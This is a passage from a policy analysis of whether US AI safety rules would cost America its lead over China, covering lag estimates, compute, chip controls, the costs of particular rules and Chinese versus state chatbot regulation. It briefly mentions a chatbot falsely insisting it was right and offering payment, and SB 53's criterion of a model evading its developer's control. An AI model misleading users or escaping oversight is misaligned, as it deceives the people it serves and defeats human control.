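Most of these models treat a country as one person with fixed goals. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that governments consist of many people with their own incentives. A president facing an election in two years, for example, may value a visible lead more than a small reduction in a long-term risk. The two-country models also omit the pressure companies face from rivals in their own country.

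Game models usually assume that both states see the same payoffs. If one state in the stag hunt above put the loss from a disaster at 40 instead of 80, it would drop its rules whatever the other did, and the more worried state would then follow. Convincing only Washington or only Beijing of the danger would therefore not be enough.

Developers are also harder to restrain when there are many of them. Rendall and colleagues describe the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for everyone. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, there would be a 41% chance that at least one went ahead. A survey they cite counted 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries in 2020, though few of them could have competed at the frontier. But a single state could also improve the outcome for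 everyone if it found a way to align such systems and shared it.

The worked game also leaves out the benefits of AI itself. The only gain in it is an advantage over a rival, so two countries that both drop their rules gain nothing. If faster progress brought each country new medicines and economic growth worth more than 12.5 in the prisoner's dilemma above, both would be better off without the rules, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. Many opponents of regulation believe something like this. Their case then depends on the benefits of AI and not on competition with China.

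Finally, the models describe a choice between racing and restraint, but legislators choose among particular rules, which differ in *g* and in how much they reduce risk. To estimate *g* for a rule, legislators would need to know how long the rule would delay American developers and how far ahead those developers are.

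## Whether China is racing and how much of a lead rules would cost

Chinese leaders talk about AI mostly in terms of its practical uses. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70% uptake of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan has no comparable target for building AI that surpasses people. According to the American bank JPMorganChase, the United States expects the most capable models to bring a lasting advantage, while China expects more from wide adoption, cheap "good enough" models and exports.

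Some Chinese statements are more ambitious. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean artificial general intelligence (AGI) or merely general-purpose AI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that his company is pursuing AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025, describing AGI as a starting point on the way to superintelligence, in the older sense of AI that far surpasses human intelligence.

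Chinese and American developers may not mean the same thing by AGI. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, in which Chinese laboratories defined AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term goal among several. A company with that goal has good reason to build better models quickly, but little reason to think that reaching AGI a few months before a rival would be decisive.

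Chinese companies also spend far less. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. American companies such as Google and Microsoft were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and China had no equivalent boom, according to Scott Alexander's essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

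Low spending could mean that Chinese leaders do not believe in a race to superintelligence, or that their companies cannot buy enough chips. People who work with Huawei's AI chips told Graylin that the chips were roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones. Alexander calls China's strategy "fast follow". He says China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Until then, it will accept AI a year or two behind America's and try to win by using it more widely in factories, robots and weapons. He infers that the Chinese, except for Liang, don't really believe in self-improving AI, since otherwise such a lag would alarm them. This inference is weak, because a country short of chips has to accept the lag whatever it believes.

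The Chinese government's priorities could also be shifting. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models, which a government that cared only about adoption would have less reason to impose. However, laboratory leaders told Graylin that nobody in government had pressed them to stop publishing their models.

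On this evidence, China is competing hard and several of its companies want AGI, but there is no public sign of a national project to reach superintelligence first. Ó hÉigeartaigh's doubts about such a race are therefore fairly well supported. But the American lead could still shrink during an American slowdown, because a follower that learns from American advances will close the gap whether or not it thinks of itself as racing.

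### How far behind Chinese models are

One way to measure the lead is to take a Chinese model's score on a set of tests, find out when an American model first reached that score, and count the days in between. Raschka (2026) did this for open-weight models on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

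Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives similar figures for September. On an index from the research group Epoch AI, the best open-weight model has trailed the best closed one by about four months on average. Mozilla also used data from METR, an organisation that measures the longest task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Open-weight models reached a given task length about 4.4 months after closed models. Because that length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, they could handle tasks longer by a factor of

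2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74.

For open-weight models the doubling time was only 3.9 months, so they were catching up, although a trend this recent could easily reverse.

Estimates of the lag tend to be longer when they cover Chinese models in general, including closed ones. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Three days later, Dario Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

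Other estimates compare scores instead of dates. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed by 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%. These percentages do not show how many months Chinese models are behind. When the best models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores bunch together, and a 3% gap may hide a large one on harder work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one set of benchmarks for all models, since every benchmark reflects when it was written.

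None of these methods measures unreleased models. OpenAI cancelled the release of a model in September over safety concerns, so public scores probably understate what American laboratories have. Chinese companies may also have better unreleased models, and Alibaba already keeps some of its models closed. Most recent estimates put the lead at three to nine months, but the true lead could be outside that range.

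### Computing power

The American lead in computing power is much larger. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of computing capacity at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, a ratio of about 6 to 1. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, put the ratio at 9 to 1 in October 2026. Researchers usually calculate such totals by counting chips and weighting each by its speed, but they have to guess how many chips smugglers have moved, so the two figures are weak evidence that the ratio has grown.

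The United States has nine times China's computing power but leads by only a few months, partly because several American companies divide that computing power among themselves. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Its research is perhaps only 1.9 times as fast, because researchers cannot run every experiment at once. Chinese developers can also narrow the gap by distilling American models or copying their methods.

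*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that the right measure is whether China can gather enough chips for at least one laboratory to match the Americans, not how many chips each country has in total. It judged that China had enough to match training runs on about 100,000 chips, and possibly runs on up to 300,000 or 500,000. But if current trends continue, a single frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030, and China's overall shortage would then matter more.

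Total computing power matters more directly for using AI. Parrack argues that even if Chinese models caught up, the United States could run about nine times as many copies as China, to do work or defend against cyberattacks. If China put half its computing power into research and one American laboratory matched it, the United States would have 17 times as much left over as China, or 15 times as much if three American laboratories each matched it. This advantage depends on American companies and agencies putting the spare capacity to good use, and China has concentrated its efforts on getting AI widely used.

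### Chip controls

American export controls are meant to preserve this advantage, but they have changed direction more than once. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The H200 is one generation older than Blackwell, which was then Nvidia's best. A Commerce Department rule in January 2026 capped shipments to China at half the volume sold to US customers and required independent testing of the chips.

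The November 2026 licensing rule for data centres in Southeast Asia and Brazil tightened controls on another route by which Chinese developers get access to advanced chips. Graylin and colleagues found that these developers still trained their best models largely on Blackwell-class chips accessed through partners abroad. Enforcing the rule could widen the US lead more than another limit on direct sales would, though the effect on Chinese models would take months to appear.

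Smuggling is a third route. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Alexander notes that the agency responsible for stopping this trade had only about $50 million a year for its work on chips.

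Graylin thinks the controls do hurt China, and that Chinese developers of the most advanced AI are not fully evading them. According to congressional projections, China will make its own equivalent of the H200 in 2028. But Chinese engineers are now used to working around shortages, so he expects each further restriction to achieve less. Several people he met also argued that laboratories short of chips do less safety testing. This is plausible, though Chinese companies have an obvious interest in saying it.

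Anthropic takes a more favourable view. It describes two scenarios for 2028, one in which the United States tightens controls and stops distillation and one in which it does neither and Chinese companies catch up. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei supports three bills, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts. Anthropic competes with the companies these measures would restrict, so its scenarios cannot replace independent estimates.

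### Alexander's estimate of what safety rules cost

Alexander tried to put a number on the cost of American safety bills in late 2025. He considered disclosure and testing rules like California's and New York's. His estimate has five steps:

1. Two non-profit organisations that already test models for dangerous behaviour, METR and Apollo Research, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company pays higher salaries, so it might spend $25 million on similar work.
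2. OpenAI's GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train. Testing would therefore add at most about a thousandth.
3. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1%.
4. The next round of proposals, outside audits and location checks for chips, might add another 1%.
5. If the United States could train a model ten times larger than China's best, a 2% increase in cost would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

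He also assumed that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years. If each equal percentage increase in computing power is worth the same amount of time, a 2% loss costs

log₁₀(1.02) × (1 to 2 years) ≈ 3 to 6 days.

That is much smaller than even a three-month lead. The least reliable number is probably the cost of training, which was a forecast. If training cost $2.5 billion instead of $25 billion, the same reasoning implies that the first round of rules would add 10% to the cost and use up about two to four weeks of the lead. Alexander considers the possibility that he is wrong by a factor of ten and that lawmakers pass ten such rules. Ten rules that each added 10% would double the cost of training and use up four to seven months, which could be the whole lead.

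Alexander's $25 million figure for staff also looks low compared with what Anthropic has since chosen to spend. The company is moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier research to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). If each cost $2 million a year in pay and computing, the total would be $200 million, or eight times Alexander's figure. That is still less than 1% of a $25 billion training run, and no law requires Anthropic to move them.

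The estimate is least reliable when a rule delays companies instead of raising their costs. A company can buy more chips to make up for a 1% increase in cost, but it can't recover a month spent waiting for an official's signature. A law that required $1 million of paperwork and a six-month wait would look almost free by Alexander's method.

Industry groups have published larger figures, but mostly for broader laws. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, calculated that the European Union's planned AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20%. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, whose cost data the think tank had used, objected that those costs applied only to the minority of systems the law treated as high-risk, and only to companies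 without existing safeguards. Opponents of American frontier laws have more often warned of delay and conflicting state rules than published estimates that others could check.

Alexander agrees that laws on the use of AI can be harmful. He criticises Colorado's 2024 law on automated decisions because it burdens schools, hospitals and small businesses, many of which might give up on AI altogether. Such a law doesn't make training models more expensive, but it could slow adoption, the part of the race where he thinks China is strongest.

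Safety rules can also save time. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months by October 2026. A testing rule that prevented one such setback might save as much time as it takes. How often it would do so is unknown, because the setbacks fell mainly on one company and might have happened even under the rule. Alexander adds that California's law makes large developers disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft. A lead is of little use if China can steal the model, so better security could offset some of the delay from regulation.

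Chip policy has much larger effects by the same measure. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, for the computing power that each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. Smuggling at the usual rate would cut this to 10 times, and large legal exports of advanced chips could cut it to about twice. If the overall US advantage eventually fell from ten times to two, the United States would lose 8 to 17 months of its lead, by Alexander's conversion. He therefore finds it odd that some officials oppose safety rules because of China but support chip exports. Supporters of exports reply that sales keep China dependent on American technology and give it less reason to develop its own. Alexander doubts this because the Chinese government wants its own chip industry anyway.

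### Why six weeks can amount to three days

The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November is a rare case of a company postponing training for safety reasons and outsiders estimating the effect. Amodei said Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

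The next day Lifland published an estimate, based on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks. He thought the model slightly underestimated the effect.

The six weeks is the delay to the start of one stage of one company's work, while the two to three days is the delay to the date when AI becomes dangerous. Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods during the company's delay. A run that starts in January can use what they learned in November and December, so it should produce a better model than an earlier run would have. Anthropic mainly loses the help the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks.

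Pretraining is also only one source of progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits to perplexity, a measure of how well a pretrained model predicts text. He acknowledged that such limits would miss advances made outside pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider the idea useful but weaker than other ways to slow down.

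Lifland found that a shorter delay of a different kind would slow AI progress more. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next. If it kept doing this as AI took over more of the research, fully automated AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Researchers could not make up the time by working on something else, because the wait recurs with every model and interrupts the use of AI to speed up its own development.

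Amodei and Lifland can both be right. With a six-week delay, Anthropic may lose customers and its place among American companies, while the date when the world has to deal with dangerous AI barely changes. The effect on the American lead over China could be smaller still, because OpenAI or Google can continue while Anthropic waits. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that the delay might not be a real sacrifice, since Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models and need its computers for later stages. Outsiders cannot rule this out from the announcement alone.

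### Which rules could cost the lead

Some rules would slow American AI research far more than others. The figures for the waiting period and the compute cap in this table come from the AI Futures Project, and the others are rough judgements.

| Rule | Likely delay to American AI research | Could it cost a lead of three to nine months? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents | Hours to days | No |
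| Testing before public release | Days, if research continues during the tests | No |
| Government approval before public release | Small, if the company can use the model internally | Unlikely, unless approval takes many months |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research | About 2 months at first, 3.5 to 5 months later | Yes, if the lead is short |
| Limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of computing power | About a year | Yes |
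| Pausing all frontier development | As long as the pause lasts | Yes, if it outlasts the lead |

Approval before release is the hardest rule to judge. It would delay a new model's release to customers, which would reduce the revenue that pays for chips and slow adoption. The company could still use the model in its own research, so frontier AI would keep advancing. If officials also had to approve internal use, that research would have to wait for an uncertain period, and a single decision by a slow or understaffed agency could use up a three-month lead. A fixed deadline for the agency would limit this risk.

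Larsen and Dean (2026) propose the limit on research in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to develop new capabilities, and the rule would make it move most of that to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. They estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that might follow if AI automates AI research, by a year. Supporters want such rules because they slow AI development, so they cannot also say that the lead is safe. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a limit with a waiting period, because the limit works immediately and the waiting period has more lasting effects.

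Even then, a year's delay in the United States would not necessarily bring China a year closer. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the important gap is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that China produces itself and those that it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other means. With less to copy, Chinese developers would slow down too. In a simple version,

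lead lost = length of the American delay × (1 − share by which Chinese progress slows).

With a nine-month lead, the United States could stop for a year without falling behind if Chinese progress slowed by a quarter. With a three-month lead, Chinese progress would have to slow by three quarters. Nobody has measured well how much it would slow, but Washington can influence this. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may contribute a lot to Chinese models and looks easier to stop than the other channels.

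## How the two countries regulate AI products in use

An American rule narrows the US lead over China less if Chinese developers already follow a similar rule, as they often do for products the public uses, such as chatbots, image generators and video feeds. China has had binding national rules on some of these products since 2022, while in the United States most such rules come from the states.

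### Who makes the rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, writes most Chinese AI rules together with other ministries. Seven bodies, including the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, English text from AGORA). Such measures bind companies under older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Standards committees then publish the technical details, such as how many answers a company must test.

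Ministries can write such rules quickly. They published draft rules for companion chatbots in December 2025, issued the final version in April 2026 and began to apply it in July. But China has no general AI law either. Its government announced plans for one in 2023, and three groups of legal scholars have since published drafts. In April 2026 two articles in state media argued against such a law, one on the grounds that "conditions are not ripe", according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. In July the state planning agency promised to speed up work on the law, as the law firm Merits & Tree noted in its monthly digest.

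The US Congress has passed narrow statutes, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate deepfake after a valid request. It has not passed a comprehensive AI law, and the states have filled much of the gap. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws targeted those that were more than "minimally burdensome", but the White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, which include many of the state rules on AI products.

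The order seems to have deterred few legislators. By June 2026 there was no sign that the administration had sued a state or withheld money under the order, and states had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reports that Colorado's law on automated decisions has become the test case in the courts.

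The bipartisan draft bill in the House, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would go further than an order can, but its three-year preemption would not affect state laws on the use of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, according to a sponsor's office, the bill would preempt a California law on training-data summaries and part of another on watermarks. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn a floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling".

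The line between development and use would be hard to draw. A state that bans chatbots from having sexual conversations with children is regulating use, but a company may have to retrain its model to comply. Judges would probably spend much of the three years deciding such cases.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that Trump could still veto stricter AI rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so supporters of a federal standard will probably have to offer him something he wants, most obviously preemption of state laws. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard has become possible.

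### Launching a chatbot in three places

Suppose a start-up trains its own model and builds a chatbot that answers questions, makes pictures and acts as a friend who remembers past conversations. It expects two million users a month and wants to launch in Shanghai, Los Angeles and New York.

In China, the start-up can develop the model without the CAC's clearance, because the 2023 measures exempt research and products that are not open to the public. Article 17 requires any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to complete a security assessment and an algorithm filing before a public launch. An earlier draft would have required an assessment from every provider (Library of Congress, 2023). The final wording is narrower but vague, and in practice regulators apply it to most public chatbots.

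The start-up has to assess its own chatbot first. Ng, in *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk, said that these assessments largely followed a technical document issued that February by the standards committee TC260. The document set pass marks:

- Staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data and find at least 96% of them acceptable.
- The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Staff review at least 1,000 of the answers and find at least 90% acceptable.
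- The chatbot refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

The provincial regulator then reviews the results and runs its own tests on the chatbot before passing the file to the CAC. Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time there from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). A company that builds its product on another developer's approved model can use a simpler registration.

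The start-up in Los Angeles can launch its chatbot without government approval. California law requires it to publish a summary of its training data. Because it has more than a million users a month, it also has to mark the pictures it generates and offer a free tool for detecting them. Its companion feature has to meet further safety rules, and New York has a similar law. Neither state tests the chatbot before launch. If the start-up were also a frontier developer, both states would require it to publish safety plans, but neither would require a licence.

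The claim that China does not regulate AI is therefore false for consumer products. China regulates them much more strictly than California or New York does, and it applies its rules to foreign companies too. In July 2026 the CAC announced that seven AI services for phones, including Apple's and Samsung's, had completed their filings. If a foreign service breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the authorities block it.

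A supporter of the race argument can reply that the filing delays a product but not the research behind it, so it slows China's adoption of AI more than its progress at the frontier. A two-month American review with the same exemption would also slow adoption more than frontier progress, although it would heavily burden a small company with no other income.

### Labels on AI-generated content

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, cover AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Providers must add a label that people can see or hear, and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the provider and the item. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and tell viewers when a post is, or appears to be, AI-generated. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

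California's law covers images, audio and video but not text. It requires a hidden label that identifies the provider and the item, while a visible label is optional for the user. Under an amended timetable, these duties apply from August 2026, and large platforms must look for hidden labels from 2027. New York's narrower rule requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers.

The hidden labels are similar enough that a company could probably design one format for both places. A screenshot usually removes either label's metadata, and a person running an open-weight model at home may never add it, so the labels help honest users and large platforms more than they hinder a determined forger.

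### Companion chatbots and children

China's companion rules took effect in July 2026. New York's law had applied since November 2025 and California's since January 2026.

| | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Telling users it is a machine** | The provider must not deliberately blur the line between human and machine | The chatbot must say so if a reasonable person might be misled | The chatbot must say so at the start and at least every three hours |
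| **Suicide and self-harm** | The provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact | The provider must publish its safety protocol and refer users to crisis services | The provider must try to detect the danger and refer users to crisis services |
| **Children** | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent under 14; different modes for different ages | A reminder to take a break every three hours; safeguards against sexual material | No separate provisions |
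| **Who enforces it** | Regulators | Injured users, by suing | The state attorney general |

The Chinese draft was stricter for companies than the final version in some ways. It covered all human-like AI, while the final version covers only services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" and excludes tutoring and office assistants. The draft would also have required a person to take over a conversation when a user seemed suicidal. Chinese regulators evidently worry about the cost to industry too, although they tightened the provisions on children in the final version.

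China's ban on virtual partners for minors is stricter than any rule in the California or New York laws. In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Governor Newsom vetoed it, fearing it would amount to a general ban for minors. Age limits are also easier to enforce in China, where online services have to verify users' identities. California's extra protections apply only when the company knows a user is a minor.

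Still, all three sets of rules address users who mistake the machine for a person and users who talk to it about suicide. A company that met the strictest version of each duty could sell much the same product in Shanghai and Los Angeles.

### Recommendation algorithms and prices

China began by regulating recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which videos, products or search results a person sees. The 2022 rules require companies to explain the basic logic of their recommendations and let users switch off personalisation, according to the law firm Han Kun. Companies must also offer a mode for minors that limits content and time, and may not use a customer's tastes or buying habits to set unreasonably different prices.

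American states have concentrated on children. In 2024, New York and California passed laws that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. Neither law gives adults the right to turn such feeds off, as China's rules do. The technology trade group NetChoice challenged California's law on free-speech grounds, but in September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand.

Since November 2025, New York has required most businesses that use customers' personal data to set individual prices to tell those customers. The practice remains legal there, whereas in China sellers can be liable for damages if they charge people different prices without justification.

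### Who pays when a chatbot causes harm

In June 2025 a user in China asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it gave a wrong campus address. The chatbot insisted that it was right, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and invited the user to sue. The user sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026, according to Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG.

The court held that the user could not reasonably treat the chatbot's promise as binding on the company. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* explains that the court also classed the chatbot as a service and applied fault liability rather than strict product liability. Under fault liability, the injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict product liability a maker pays for harm caused by a defect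 even if it was careful.

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court made fault the default basis for liability in AI cases nationwide. Its opinions do not create new law, but lower courts are expected to follow them. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system is, what risks the company could foresee and what it did to prevent harm. Zhao reports in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the court chose the fault rule partly to avoid discouraging innovation. In March the court's president had told the legislature that judges understood the "margin for error" new technology needs, according to Dang of the *South China Morning Post*.

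The opinions do give injured people some help. A provider that ignores a proper notice about content violating someone's personal rights can be liable for the resulting harm. In a copyright case, a court can order a developer to produce its training records, which a claimant could not otherwise obtain. Newsgd's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* reports that a victim can also ask for an urgent injunction, for example against a sexual deepfake. The court left open whether training on copyrighted works without permission is legal, so OpenAI's claim that Chinese developers can train on whatever they like is uncertain.

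American companies may face the greater risk in court. The United States has no national standard, and judges apply each state's ordinary law. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product-liability claims to proceed, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. The company settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. Other families have brought similar suits, including one against OpenAI. California has also barred companies from arguing in their defence that the AI acted on its own.

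If a chatbot gave a teenager dangerous advice despite careful testing, a Chinese developer sued over it would probably win by showing that its precautions were reasonable. An American developer might have to defend the chatbot's design before a jury, and could owe punitive damages if the jury found its conduct bad enough. People who say that American regulation favours China seldom mention this difference, perhaps because it comes from courts rather than new AI laws.

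### What regulators have enforced

On 30 April 2026 the CAC announced a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI. It covered disinformation, harm to minors, "digital swill" (low-grade AI content) and companies' compliance with the registration rules (CGTN's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026)).

The first phase focused on AI products. By July the authorities had removed more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents, along with nine open-source datasets, according to *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* ("China's internet regulator takes stock of its AI campaign") (Wang, 2026). The targets included companies that had failed to register models, review their safety properly or label their output.

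The second phase targeted content. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported in September that regulators had removed 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The CAC published seven groups of typical cases, which National Business Daily's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reprinted in full. Six concern people who posted AI material or promoted tools for running fake accounts, and only one concerns AI products, in which agents had produced sexual content and other material harmful to minors.

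These totals come from the regulator, and a count of deleted posts is weak evidence of how often developers face serious penalties. But the regulator does act against large companies. The CAC sanctioned Jianying and Jimeng, two apps from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, for labelling violations (Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). In 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of a companion app to prison because the app produced obscene conversations, and an appeal court heard their case in January 2026.

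American enforcement is much smaller in scale and relies on lawsuits. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that it endangered children. The same month, Ashley St. Clair sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over sexualised deepfakes that she said its Grok chatbot had made of her. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates consumer protection, can also act against deceptive claims about AI products.

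The two systems burden companies in different ways that a comparison of the statutes alone would miss. A Chinese company can have its app removed from the app stores within days, and companies seldom challenge the CAC in court. An American company can keep selling while it contests a case for years, but it may eventually pay far more.

### Political content

The largest difference between the two systems is political control over AI output. Article 4 of the 2023 measures requires generative AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and forbids content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The wording is broad enough to cover ordinary political criticism, and Chinese chatbots commonly refuse to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

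The 2026 campaign extended this control to culture. The first published cases involved accounts that had used AI to invent lurid plots and change the main characters in two classic novels, *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* and *Journey to the West*. An American state that punished people for such parodies would lose in court.

China's AI rules cover more than censorship, though. Of the 31 risks that TC260 lists, eight are violations of socialist values, a group that also includes terrorism, violence and obscenity. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as stealing trade secrets, and seven concern harm to individuals, including invasions of privacy. The other two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in services where mistakes are especially dangerous, such as medical advice. The off switch for recommendations, the pricing rules and most of the companion rules have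 little to do with protecting the Communist Party.

Counting risks probably understates how much work political control takes. A chatbot cannot pass the tests by refusing every political question, because the questions it should answer include some about China's political system and history. Developers therefore have to train it to tell acceptable questions from forbidden ones and to give acceptable answers. Officials in Beijing have also told platforms to upgrade their review systems to catch new variants of banned material, Xinhua reported. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* that the company's model had failed its first review for reasons that were not very clear, and that the whole process took months.

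Nobody has published how much of the two-month filing time is spent on politics, so the Chinese figure is a poor guide to how long an American safety review would take. A review confined to fraud, child safety and dangerous advice could be much faster, or it could be slower if it tested those dangers more thoroughly.

Some US government policies also address the political slant of chatbots. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of "ideological neutrality". In July 2026 the FTC proposed treating it as deceptive for a company to call its AI objective while secretly steering its answers. These policies could put pressure on developers, but they cover only federal purchases and misleading claims, and the First Amendment would prevent most attempts to ban political opinions. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election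 deepfakes, one of them for violating free speech.

No common rule could include the political part of China's system, because American courts would not allow it, and the Communist Party is very unlikely to give it up. The two countries also could not use the simplest kind of agreement, in which each accepts the other's approval of a product. A Chinese filing certifies a product's political answers along with everything else, so the US government could not recognise it as a safety certificate. Negotiators would have to agree on individual duties, such as hidden labels or a response to suicidal users, and leave each government to decide what else a chatbot may say.

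## How the two countries regulate their most capable models

Hidden labels and self-harm protocols do little to stop a model from helping someone make a virus or from escaping its developer's control. China regulates chatbots more strictly than California or New York does, but most of what it has published about severe risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control is guidance. California has a binding law on these risks, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Neither national government requires developers to test their most capable models for these risks.

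### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

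The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done at least one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
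- evaded the control of its developer or user

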